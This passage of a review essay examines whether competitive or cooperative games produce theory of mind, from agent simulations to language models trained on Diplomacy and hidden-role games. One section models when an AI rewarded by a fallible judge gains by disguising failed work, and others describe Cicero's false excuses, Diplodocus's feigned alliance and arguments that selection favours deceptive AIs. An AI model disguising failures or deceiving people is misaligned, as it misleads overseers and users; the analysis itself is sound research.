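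A zero-order sender treats the receiver like a machine with unlabelled buttons. It tries a sequence of moves, sees how the receiver responds, and expects the same response next time. Suppose it moves right, up, left and left, hoping that the receiver will go to square 3, but the receiver goes to square 6. The sender now expects those moves to send the receiver to square 6, so it saves them for when 6 is the target. But the receiver has learned from the same failure that those moves do not mean 6, so the two now interpret them in conflicting ways.

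A first-order sender avoids some of this confusion by working out how it would interpret its own moves if it were the receiver. A first-order receiver can make sense of a signal it has never seen. If the two already have a signal for square 3, the sender would have used that signal to mean square 3, so a new signal probably means some other square.

De Weerd and colleagues found that first- and second-order theory of mind can help a pair set up communication faster, but how much the higher orders help depends on whether the sender or the receiver has them. In some cases, pairs did better when they reasoned at lower orders. Once a signal has worked, both players do best to repeat it, so theory of mind probably no longer helps.

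The result gives the Vygotskian account some support, because people who point or gesture without an agreed code face a similar problem. But the agents solve it without anything like shared intentionality, and a zero-order agent cannot even represent that its partner wants the same outcome.

### Negotiation

In a negotiation, both sides gain from a good deal, but each wants the larger share. The Groningen group studied negotiation with Colored Trails, a board game researchers use to test bargaining. Players start at the centre of a five-by-five board of coloured squares and try to reach a goal square. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Each player has four chips, often in the wrong colours, so both may gain by trading.

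*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) describes a version in which two players take turns to make offers until one accepts or walks away. Neither knows which of 12 squares is the other's goal. Each player receives 100 points for each step towards their own goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip, and loses one point for every round of bargaining.

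A zero-order agent learns only which offers tend to succeed, for instance that partners are more likely to accept when they receive more chips. A first-order agent infers its partner's goal from the chips the partner requests. If the partner requests a black chip, its goal is probably a square that a black chip would help it reach. A second-order agent takes into account that its own offers reveal its goal in the same way. It can make an offer that rules out five of the squares its partner might suspect, one that rules out only two, or one that points to the wrong goal. It chooses the offer it expects to bring the most points, whether that offer informs or misleads its partner.

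Two zero-order agents can do surprisingly well together. Pairs with learning speeds of around 0.2 gained over 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. But each agent can get more by adjusting less to the other. An agent with a learning speed of zero repeats the same offer until its partner gives in, so two such agents never agree. Selection for individual success would therefore push zero-order agents towards a failure to agree that leaves both worse off, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

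A first-order agent prevents the breakdown because it looks for a deal that its partner would also want. The stubborn zero-order partner then takes the larger share. The first-order agent still benefits from theory of mind, since a small share is better than none, but it does worse than its partner, which has no theory of mind.

Second-order theory of mind brought much greater benefits. Second-order agents usually got the larger share from first-order partners, and two second-order agents split the gains about equally. The learning speed that was best for each agent was also best for the pair, so neither had a reason to become more stubborn. De Weerd and colleagues emphasise that this cooperation comes from "calculated selfishness", because the agents place no value on fairness or on their partner's score. Theory of mind did not increase the total gains. The best result for two second-order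 agents was below the best for two zero-order agents, partly because the second-order agents bargained for longer.

The researchers also had 27 students negotiate with the agents, without telling them that the agents differed in theory of mind. The students finished about 60 points ahead of zero-order agents, 50 points behind first-order agents and roughly level with second-order ones. Their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they played with second-order agents, and this change took only a few games. People apparently can reason at this depth but do not always do so.

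### When experience stops helping

These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why theory of mind helped more in some than in others. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) kept the type of game the same and varied how much it changed from one round to the next. The game has three agents, who can all see one another's chips and goals. Two of them, the allocator and the competitor, each make one offer to the third, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. The allocator therefore has to cooperate with the responder while competing with the other bidder.

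The researchers measured how much the allocator gained from one more negotiation after 1,000 practice games, averaged over 5,000 runs. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a zero-order allocator facing a zero-order competitor gained about 15 points, and a first-order allocator gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the zero-order allocator gained nothing and the first-order allocator gained 22. There are about 300 quadrillion ways to colour the board, so a record of which offers worked on earlier boards was no use, but a first-order agent could still consider what the responder needed.

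Agents gained further from second- and third-order theory of mind when their competitor also had theory of mind, but not from fourth-order theory of mind. First- and second-order theory of mind also benefited the responder, but third-order theory of mind benefited only the agent that had it.

The responder benefited most. On the unchanging board, when both bidders went from zero to second order, each bidder's average gain fell slightly, from 15.0 points to 14.4, while the responder's rose from 21.4 to 28.1. Each bidder had to offer more because its rival was offering more. When competitors get better at modelling each other, they can end up no better off, while whoever chooses between them benefits.

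De Weerd and colleagues use these results to explain why higher orders of theory of mind usually help more in competitive games than in cooperative ones. Competitors try to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies, so opponents who rely on past patterns do badly. Partners try to be predictable, as when choosing a side of the road to drive on, so a simple learner can keep up with them. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly, because it varied the board rather than the players' wish to be predictable.

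Unpredictability can also make theory of mind less useful. The group's 2013 study included a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two different moves beat each move. An agent that expects paper then has two equally good answers, and its opponent cannot tell which it will choose. Theory of mind helped less in this version, and it would not help against a player who chooses moves at random. It seems most useful when the other player's behaviour is hard to predict from past behaviour but follows from goals that can be inferred.

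### What selection favours

Winning against a particular opponent is different from spreading through a population. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents of orders zero to four that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence. The agents repeatedly played one another at hide and seek, which has the same structure as matching pennies, and at battle of the sexes, in which two players want to do the same thing but prefer different options.

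The researchers then let the population evolve. If a type makes up a share x of the population and earns f, while the average member earns m, its share changes at the rate

x(f − m)

so types that do better than average become more common. In hide and seek, the zero-order agents died out first, then the first-order agents and so on, until only the fourth-order agents remained. In battle of the sexes, the population settled at about two-thirds second-order agents and one-third first-order agents. Deeper reasoners disappeared even though reasoning cost nothing in the model. One therefore doesn't need to assume that large brains are expensive to explain why people's theory of mind is limited.

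Deeper modelling of the other player stops helping in battle of the sexes because being predicted does no harm there. A less sophisticated agent can do very well with a more sophisticated partner, and first-order agents did best in such pairs. Two zero-order agents, or two first-order agents, failed to coordinate because each predicted the other no better than chance. Two second-order agents coordinated when one came to treat its partner as zero-order and the other came to treat its partner as first-order. Both were wrong, but their mistakes were compatible, and a third or fourth order could add little.

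When agents played both games, the population stayed mostly at first and second order if battle of the sexes made up a large enough share of the games. The longer each game lasted, the smaller that share needed to be. In mixtures of the two games, zero-order agents survived only when each game lasted one round. Adding agents that learn only from rewards, and others that play the standard game-theoretic solution, left most of these results unchanged.

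Battle of the sexes, which Devaine and colleagues call cooperative, is a mixed-motive game in the sense used here because each player prefers a different meeting point. They therefore compare pure rivalry with partly shared interests. Their hide-and-seek result conflicts with the finding that fourth-order agents had no advantage in rock-paper-scissors. The Groningen agents learn by a simpler rule, so how much deeper modelling helps in a contest may depend on how well the agents learn as well as on the game.

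In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) found another way limited depth can arise. Their agents play the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a pot of money double. Whoever ends the game gets 80% of the pot.

| When the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
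| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, player 2 gets more by taking (3.20) than by waiting (1.60). Player 1 can foresee this and should take at step 3. Player 2 can foresee that and should take at step 2. The same reasoning applies at step 1, so if both players are perfectly rational, player 1 ends the game immediately by taking 0.40, and player 2 gets 0.10. In experiments, most people take between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

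Each simulated agent has a starting belief about when players take and a number of levels of reasoning. Suppose Alice starts from step 3 and reasons two levels deep. She thinks Bob expects her to take at step 3 and will therefore take at step 2, so she takes at step 1. At each level, an agent may also make a mistake and settle on a step that is too early or too late.

In a population of 500, agents that reasoned to a limited depth came to dominate, and most of them started from optimistic beliefs about how long others would wait. An agent that starts from an optimistic belief and reasons back a little way stops in the middle of the game, as real people tend to do. More frequent mistakes favoured shallower reasoning, and stronger selection favoured deeper reasoning. When the pot did not grow, agents had less to gain by waiting, and those with little or no theory of mind did well.

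Lenaerts and colleagues chose the rate of mistakes and the strength of selection to fit human data, so the close match with human behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory of mind in their model is also only a habit of reasoning from a fixed guess. The agents learn nothing about the particular partner they face, whereas mind-reading usually involves paying attention to how other people behave.

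Neither of these models penalises agents for the time they spend interacting. In *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, a master's thesis at Groningen, Berends (2025) had agents with zero-, first- and second-order theory of mind trade resources that they needed to survive. Theory of mind helped agents in individual negotiations, as in the earlier studies. Yet the agents without it outlasted the others, because negotiations that involved theory of mind took longer and agents often failed to collect enough resources in time. The same happened when agents could remember their partners and refuse to deal with those that had proved incompatible.

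### A player that cares about its own kind

None of these agents values anyone else's payoff, so in the prisoner's dilemma, Devaine and colleagues' agents defect whatever their order of theory of mind. To get cooperation there, a designer has to change the agents' objectives.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, adds other players' payoffs to its own, weighted by how likely it thinks they are to be Bayesian Reciprocators too. With one partner, it maximises

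U = own payoff + p × partner's payoff

where p is the probability that the partner is of its own type. Suppose it can pay 1 to give the partner 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3p and refusing is worth 0, so it gives when p is above one third. If the same sacrifice gave the partner 10, it would need only a probability above one tenth. The rule therefore requires less trust when help is cheap or very useful.

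The agent needs theory of mind to estimate p. As an illustration, say that it starts at p = 0.5, and that its own type gives 90% of the time to a partner it trusts, while a selfish type gives 10% of the time by mistake. If the partner refuses, Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

and the agent stops giving. But a fellow Reciprocator would also refuse if it had reason to think that the agent was selfish. In that case the refusal is hardly evidence of selfishness, and p should stay near 0.5. To interpret the refusal correctly, the agent has to consider what its partner believes about it. Tit-for-tat cannot do this and simply punishes every refusal.

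The Bayesian Reciprocator beat fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and Pavlov in evolutionary competition, and it kept cooperation going across a wider range of games and error rates. It can handle games it has never played, where copying the partner's last move may make no sense, and it can judge a stranger by watching how they treat others.

The agent's designers call it parochial because it gives weight only to the welfare of players that cooperate in the same way it does. A player who helps everybody is a different type, so in principle the agent gives their welfare no weight. This weighting protects the agent from exploitation, but the designers built it into the agent's values. The agent uses theory of mind only to identify the players it applies to.

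### No game has a monopoly

No kind of game uniquely favours theory of mind in these simulations. First-order theory of mind can help agents win contests, agree on signals and rescue negotiations, and second-order theory of mind often helps them further. The simulated stag hunters described earlier also coordinated better when they modelled one another. The case for deeper modelling is strongest in competitive games, but even there most studies find little benefit beyond the second or third order. A simple contest may reward memory more than theory of mind, and a negotiation on a constantly changing board may reward theory of mind more than either a contest or a partnership. The Machiavellian and Vygotskian accounts therefore each fit some of the games in which theory of mind helps, but neither fits all of them.

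The measured benefit of theory of mind depends heavily on the agent used for comparison, which researchers also design. In the 2022 negotiations, the zero-order agent, which lacked theory of mind, kept a separate record for every board, so it had no relevant experience on a new board and gained nothing. In the earlier two-player negotiations, the zero-order agent also met a new board every time, but it grouped offers by how many chips changed hands and learned to make offers that benefited both sides. Some of the 22-point advantage of first-order theory of mind in the 2022 study may therefore come from the zero-order agent's inability to generalise. A fairer test would give the simpler agent the best way of learning from experience that does not involve modelling minds.

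The agents with theory of mind have their own advantage, because they predict others by asking what they would do in the same position, which works well when everyone is built the same way. The Groningen agents often wrongly assumed that their opponents learned at the same speed as they did, and many still benefited from theory of mind. But the students they negotiated with were the only opponents they faced whose minds worked on different principles.

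In all these studies, researchers built the ability to model other minds into the agents. The results show when that ability would be useful to an agent that already has it and, in the evolutionary models, when it would spread, but not that playing the game would create it. A language model that learns from rewards has to develop such reasoning itself or draw on what it learned from human writing. If remembering an opponent's habits earns the same reward, training may teach the model only to do that.

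## What each position predicts about trained AI

Byrne, Tomasello, and McNally and Jackson wrote about animals and people, not machine learning, so most of the predictions about AI are inferences from their hypotheses rather than claims they made. A failed prediction counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that training resembles evolution.

### Other agents as a source of new lessons

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, makes the most explicit link between these hypotheses and AI. It starts from the problem that learning systems run out of new things to learn. A model trained on a fixed collection of text is limited to what the text contains. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own experience, but in a small, unchanging world it soon finds actions that bring reward,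 repeats them and stops learning.

Other agents can prevent this, because whenever one of them finds a better strategy, the rest face a new problem. Researchers call such a self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum. In self-play, for example, a beginner trains against a copy of itself and wins some games from the start, whereas a beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so would never get a reward to learn from.

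Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe "Machiavellian selection", an arms race in social understanding, as one of several autocurricula. In their example, lasting relationships make it worthwhile to return favours. This gives cheats an opportunity, which selects for better detection of cheating and better ways to disguise it. The group cites Byrne, but this sequence begins with cooperation. It fits the view that cooperation and deceit drive each other more closely than it fits the narrow view that outwitting rivals came first.

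Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that arms races alone are enough. As players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, the strategies worth using narrow to a small set that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Strong players then keep meeting the same few strategies, so they stop getting new experience. If this is right, an AI system should learn a lot from two-player contests at first and then very little.

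Cooperative training has a different weakness. Designers have given teams of robots or software agents shared incentives to get them to divide up tasks or settle on conventions, but according to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, these systems tend to be brittle and cope badly with new situations. A likely reason is that partners with a shared reward stop exploring once they have a convention that works. For example, two drivers who have learned to keep left get no practice with a driver who keeps right.

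Similarly, animals often become simpler when the members of their group come to share nearly all their interests. Some social insects have specialised castes with smaller brains, and social mammals that live in groups of closer relatives form fewer coalitions and have smaller brains. Cooperation may require the most intelligence when partners could let each other down.

### The predictions compared

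The table uses the narrow version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, about outwitting rivals, because the broad version is compatible with almost any result.

| Position | Skill from competitive rewards | Skill from persuasion rewards | Skill from cooperative rewards | Disposition expected | What should transfer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machiavellian** | Large gains in reading and misleading others | Large gains in influence if listeners learn to resist | Small gains that stop once partners have a convention | Deceit where it pays, friendliness where allies are useful | Social reading, from rivals to partners | Cooperative training teaches social reading just as well, even against rivals |
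| **Vygotskian** | Better prediction of opponents, but little skill at working together | Better influence, but no habit of informing others for their benefit | Large gains in communication and coordination | Helpfulness, if training involves joint goals | Coordination and helpfulness, to new partners | Competitive training produces equally good partners |
| **Cooperation and deceit drive each other** | Modest gains in two-player contests, larger ones where players can form alliances | Gains in both honest and misleading influence while listeners improve | Small gains with reliable partners, large ones when partners may cheat | Conditional cooperation, with deceit where detection is poor | Skill at judging partners, to strangers | Mixed-motive training teaches no more than pure contests or pure teamwork |

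The predictions in the disposition column are the least secure, especially for the Machiavellian hypothesis, which explains where an ability came from, not how individuals use it. The Vygotskian hypothesis makes a firmer prediction because shared intentionality includes a motive as well as an ability. But agents that receive the same reward do not necessarily have a joint goal, so a Vygotskian could dismiss a failed experiment by saying that the agents shared only a reward. A fair test would have to include what Tomasello thinks matters, such as communication, complementary roles and chances to help a partner.

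Persuasion can be a cooperative or a competitive game. A buyer and an honest seller both gain from a good sale, whereas a swindler gains at the buyer's expense. Persuasion produces an arms race only if the listeners learn. A model that practises on an unchanging audience may just memorise what works on that audience.

The Machiavellian position and the view that cooperation and deceit drive each other also differ over where deceit should appear. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes deception as "inherently a competitive phenomenon" and studies it in an auction-like setting, where two AI agents with private information about their own abilities compete for a client. The agents are rivals, but they have an incentive to mislead the client, who is looking for someone to work with. McNally and Jackson's model would predict deceit here because the client is willing to trust somebody. An experimenter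 could separate the two explanations by keeping the rivalry and removing the trust, for instance by having a program check every claim.

A small change in the reward can turn a mixed-motive game into a competitive one. If each suspect in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier receives their own payoff minus the other's, mutual cooperation gives −1 − (−1) = 0 and mutual defection gives −3 − (−3) = 0, so the suspects no longer gain anything by both cooperating. A suspect who defects while the other cooperates gets 0 − (−4) = 4. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) also reports earlier work in which deception becomes the best strategy for agents that care about doing better than others. Such agents may be impossible to deter, because they will accept a loss to inflict a larger one on others.

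All three positions would therefore predict more conflict from rewarding relative performance than from rewarding absolute performance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers that arise when AI systems interact, lists whether this happens among the questions researchers had largely left unanswered. It also raises the question of whether such effects persist after further training or outside the situations used in training.

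The cleanest test would be to train copies of the same model on the same game, changing only the reward. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) presents a simulated world for such comparisons, where agents can share tools and learn from one another, and researchers can make the rewards more competitive or more cooperative. After training, researchers would need to test the models with unfamiliar partners and opponents, in situations where the same social skill could be used to help or to exploit.

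A good score in the training game would not show that a program understands other players. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, note that programs have mastered chess and Go through self-play without theory of mind. Another program learned Colored Trails, the negotiation game described earlier, from records of human play. It did about as well as an agent with explicit theory of mind, using only statistical patterns. Competitive training may therefore produce a program that wins without understanding its opponents. That would count against the Machiavellian prediction without refuting it, since chess poses few social problems.

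### A judge who can be fooled

McNally and Jackson's condition for the spread of deceivers can also be applied to a model rewarded for seeming cooperative to a human or automated judge. *The evolution of deception* likewise treats deception by natural or artificial agents as uncooperative behaviour that looks cooperative to its target. The five quantities in the condition translate as follows.

| Symbol | In the animal model | For a model facing a judge |
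|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit of receiving help | Reward for work the judge accepts |
| c | Cost of helping | Reward lost by doing the work honestly, for example through penalties for long answers |
| d | Cost of hiding a defection | Reward lost by making bad work look good |
| q | Chance that a cooperator fails to recognise a deceiver | Chance that the judge misses the disguise |
| s | Chance of helping a defector anyway | Chance that the judge rewards bad work with no disguise |

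Honest work earns b − c, and disguised bad work earns b(q + s − qs) − d on average. The disguise therefore pays if

c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s)

On the left is what the model saves by faking the work, and on the right is the reward it can expect to lose by getting caught. Some tasks are too hard for the model to do at all, in which case the honest option is to admit failure. That earns bs, the payoff of an honest defector, so a disguise pays if

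bq(1 − s) > d

Suppose b = 10, d = 1 and s = 0.05. The table gives the share of disguises the judge would have to miss for deception to be worthwhile. In the last column, a caught deceiver also loses 10 points, while a model that admits failure is not penalized.

| Task | Honest option | Deception pays if the judge misses more than | With a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (c = 3) | Do the work | 79% | 89% |
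| Hard (c = 8) | Do the work | 26% | 63% |
| Impossible | Admit failure | 11% | 55% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern gives a testable prediction that deception should be most common on tasks the model finds hard or impossible, even if the judge is equally good at checking all tasks. This matches McNally and Jackson's prediction that animals should deceive more when cooperation requires a greater sacrifice. Developers could reduce the incentive by checking work better, penalising disguised failures or rewarding models for admitting failure. For example, if admitting failure earned 3 points, disguising it on an impossible task would earn more on average only if the judge missed more than 37% of disguises, even with no penalty for being caught.

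*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a related result from a different assumption. In one of its models, an AI's success is the sum of its real capability and its ability to manipulate evaluators, and the two vary independently. Evolution then increases both, so AIs do not become less deceptive as they become more capable. The paper suggests that evaluating AIs by objective criteria, without human judgement, could remove the pressure to deceive human judges, although AIs might still exploit the criteria.

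The analogy between animals and judges is imperfect in several ways. Animals in McNally and Jackson's model both give and receive help, and deceivers run out of victims as they replace the cooperators. A judge does not disappear, so deception can keep earning rewards indefinitely. In the version of the model where deception lasts, it also becomes less effective as it spreads. An automated judge that never changes does not impose this limit, and q may even rise as the AI learns what the judge overlooks.

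If the judge does improve, disguises may become less effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a financial market. They found that spoofers could adapt to evade better detectors, but their spoofing then worked less well, much as a spammer who misspells words to get past a filter makes the message less convincing. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) found in simulations that investigators needed one more order of theory of mind than deceivers to gain an advantage over them. A judge that is only as sophisticated as the model may therefore be at a disadvantage.

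The condition also shows only that a disguise would be rewarded. Training may still not produce one, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model has already tried. If misleading answers happen to get better scores, training will make them more common even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

### Where training differs from evolution

Natural selection acts on many organisms, while training usually adjusts one network. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares those adjustments to the development of a single organism, and evolution to the choices of developers and users about which models to keep. On this comparison, Vygotsky's original claim about how children learn through shared activities is a better guide to training than any claim about ancestral primates. The prediction that honest and deceptive types will settle into a stable mixture is weaker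 for training, because a single network has no separate types to mix, though it could still learn to be honest in some situations and deceptive in others. Predictions about how much intelligence a game will produce are also weaker, because a developer normally fixes the size of the network in advance, whereas selection can enlarge a brain.

Language models also learn first from human writing, which includes stories about friends, swindlers and spies. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that apparent deception by language models is largely a continuation of such stories, because a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might do. Even if he is right, a misleading answer can do the same harm whatever its source. Human writing may also pass on habits that make conflict more likely, such as treating every negotiation as zero-sum.

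*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of AI agents played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini often fell below 60%. The selection was the same for all three, so the models' earlier training probably accounts for much of the difference. These were 2024 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about their successors. But the influence of earlier training weakens every prediction in the table about where a skill came from, so researchers need to test the same model before and after it plays the game.

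The payoffs of social life in the wild depend on food, mates and predators, but a developer can choose the payoffs in training. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his colleague Simon Friederich compare this with animal breeding. They note that breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, so a contest for survival need not produce aggression. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so domestication does not guarantee safety. A developer can reward winning and penalise lying in the same game, which weakens the prediction that competition makes an AI system deceitful or hostile. Boudry adds that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about social AI, because a chess program has no way to deceive or manipulate its owners.

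But a developer can reward only what they can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, warn that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The developer, too, is therefore a fallible judge. The developer's control over rewards weakens the prediction of deceit most where cheating is easy to detect.

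Training also lacks kinship and lasting reputation unless designers add them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that cooperating mammals do not have to learn to solve social dilemmas from scratch. Hormones such as oxytocin help a mother bond with her young, and similar mechanisms support friendships and alliances. Designers can try to supply a substitute. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes training interacting agents using inclusive fitness, in which an individual also benefits from its relatives' success. In competitive self-play, however, the reward still sets copies of an agent against each other, even though they might seem like ideal relatives.

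Reputation requires memory, as it did for the chimpanzees that came to mistrust Puist. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) ran 20 experiments in which language models played poker, varying whether the models had memory and whether they had specialist knowledge of the game. The models showed signs of modelling their opponents only when they had memory. Knowledge of poker made their deception more precise but was not needed for modelling opponents. The lack of kinship mainly weakens the Vygotskian prediction of helpfulness, since human children may bring a motive to shared activities that a network lacks. The lack of reputation weakens the prediction of conditional cooperation and removes one of the main checks on deceit.

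After training, developers and customers select among the models. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive others and gain power. Boudry and Friederich reply that people decide which systems to copy and can reject the deceitful ones. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels also distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. But Müller, Szathmáry and Steels object that even if companies select for docility, online platforms may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are unlikely to produce one type of AI, and that laboratories retrain models that deceive.

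Retraining can remove only the deception that someone notices, so it could also favour deception that is harder to detect. Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection, in which a selfish AI hides its motives from the people selecting it, and reply that it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply fairly answers a claim about scheming agents, but it does not apply to McNally and Jackson's deceivers, which need no motives, only behaviour that gets past the judge.

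Developers and markets also select for certain behaviors in the AI systems people use, which makes forecasts based on a single training game less reliable. If a model learns to deceive in a competitive game, the company might train that habit away before release. A model trained to cooperate might later learn to flatter customers because flattery increases sales.

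## What competitive games teach AI systems

Games are convenient for training AI systems because the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge how well a system behaved. In the most informative experiments on social skill, from 2026, researchers trained language models on games that players win largely by talking. They then tested the models on other games and, in one case, in ordinary conversations where the model had something to hide.

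### Hide-and-seek and Diplomacy

Earlier work had shown that rivalry can produce inventive behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The researchers counted six phases of strategy, each of which put new pressure on the other team to adapt. The agents mostly learned to use objects and coordinate with teammates, and they could probably play well without working out what an opponent believed.

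The board game Diplomacy is more socially demanding. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private before they all move their armies and fleets at the same time. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, point out that the game is zero-sum, yet players need allies, and no promise is binding. In the human games they analysed, players who built rapport tended to gain more territory in the same game year. Diplomacy therefore resembles the primate groups that Byrne describes, where friendship is one way to get ahead.

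In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy at a human level by combining a language model with strategic planning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account of its behaviour from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player involved in its development. Cicero's designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it would do. When it planned to attack a player, a filter rejected every honest message as bad strategy, and Cicero sent that player nothing. Afterwards it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, unless it had used the same excuse on them before.

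Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The designers' rule banned only lies about plans, so it left Cicero free to mislead people in other ways, including with a false excuse about the past.

Meta's other program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without messages. In one game it moved into Zijlstra's territory, then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, which he took as an offer of alliance. After he left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack. The trick resembles the chimpanzee Puist's false offer of reconciliation. Both programs learned from human play as well as through reinforcement learning, so neither shows what competition alone would teach.

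### Training on hidden-role games

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three hidden-role games and testing it on three others. In each game, most players try to identify a hidden minority, who try to avoid detection.

| Game | Use | What sets the hidden side apart |
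|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves know each other and kill a player each night |
| Undercover | Training | Two players have a slightly different secret word from the other four |
| Insider | Training | One player already knows the word that the others are trying to guess |
| Spyfall | Testing | One player does not know the secret location |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies can secretly make the team's missions fail |
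| Chameleon | Testing | One player does not know the secret word that the others hint at |

The model first learned to imitate turns from games that three stronger models had won, then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses alone. During reinforcement learning, it played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, played the other side.

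The model played each deal of roles and seats eight times. The training algorithm then compared the reward r from each game with the average for those eight games:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If the model won two of the eight, each win would score about 1.73 and each loss about −0.58. Training would make the model's choices in the wins more likely and those in the losses less likely. Comparing replays of one deal removes some of the luck, because the model isn't rewarded just for being dealt an easy role. But every turn in a game gets the same score, so training reinforces even a foolish remark if the team wins.

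The table shows the percentage of games that models of three sizes won against Gemma-3-27B. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training changes.

| Model size | Trained games: at the start | After imitation | After reinforcement | New games: at the start | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 29 | 49 | 81 | 20 | 33 | 37 |
| 4 billion | 33 | 57 | 81 | 39 | 40 | 54 |
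| 32 billion | 42 | 61 | 82 | 46 | 48 | 56 |

Imitation produced about half of the four-billion-parameter model's improvement on the trained games but almost none on the new ones, where almost all of it came from playing to win. A strategy guide that GPT-5 wrote for each game raised the same model's win rate to only 42% on the trained games and 43% on the new ones.

The 54% on new games is the best result from an unstable process. When He and colleagues repeated the training, wins on new games rose to 51% and then fell to 38%, slightly below the level after imitation. Ten runs that used less compute ended with an average of 46%, and all ten finished above the level after imitation. The main run also deteriorated after 180 rounds of training. By round 240, the model won more of the trained games (86%) but only 45% of the new ones. In one example, the model had guessed the secret word correctly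 as the Chameleon at round 180, but at round 240 it said that it needed to eat some cheese and guessed its own clue.

Players on the majority side became better at working together. In the new games, the share of their votes cast for a hidden player rose from 47% after imitation to 64% at round 180. In Werewolves, one villager, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. After reinforcement, Seers announced their findings more often, and all the villagers voted together in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. They united against a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games and won 36 of those 37.

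Some of this coordination required little understanding. The share of speeches that copied an earlier one almost word for word rose from 19% to 43%. In one game the Seer accused two players of pushing for a villager named Shirley to be targeted. The other villagers repeated the accusation word for word, and so did Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Repeating the Seer works when all the villagers are copies of one model, but it is a poor substitute for judging who is lying. Copying cannot explain the better voting in Spyfall or Chameleon, which have no Seer, so the model probably also learned to read other players to some degree.

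He and colleagues also ranked the models against nine others in 17 competitive games. Reinforcement training raised the three models' overall ratings, mainly by improving their play in hidden-role games. The smallest and largest models also got better at bargaining, but none of the three improved significantly at bluffing games or simple payoff-table games. The training seems to have taught skills for hidden-role games, with some spillover to bargaining, rather than general social intelligence.

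### An arms race that broke down

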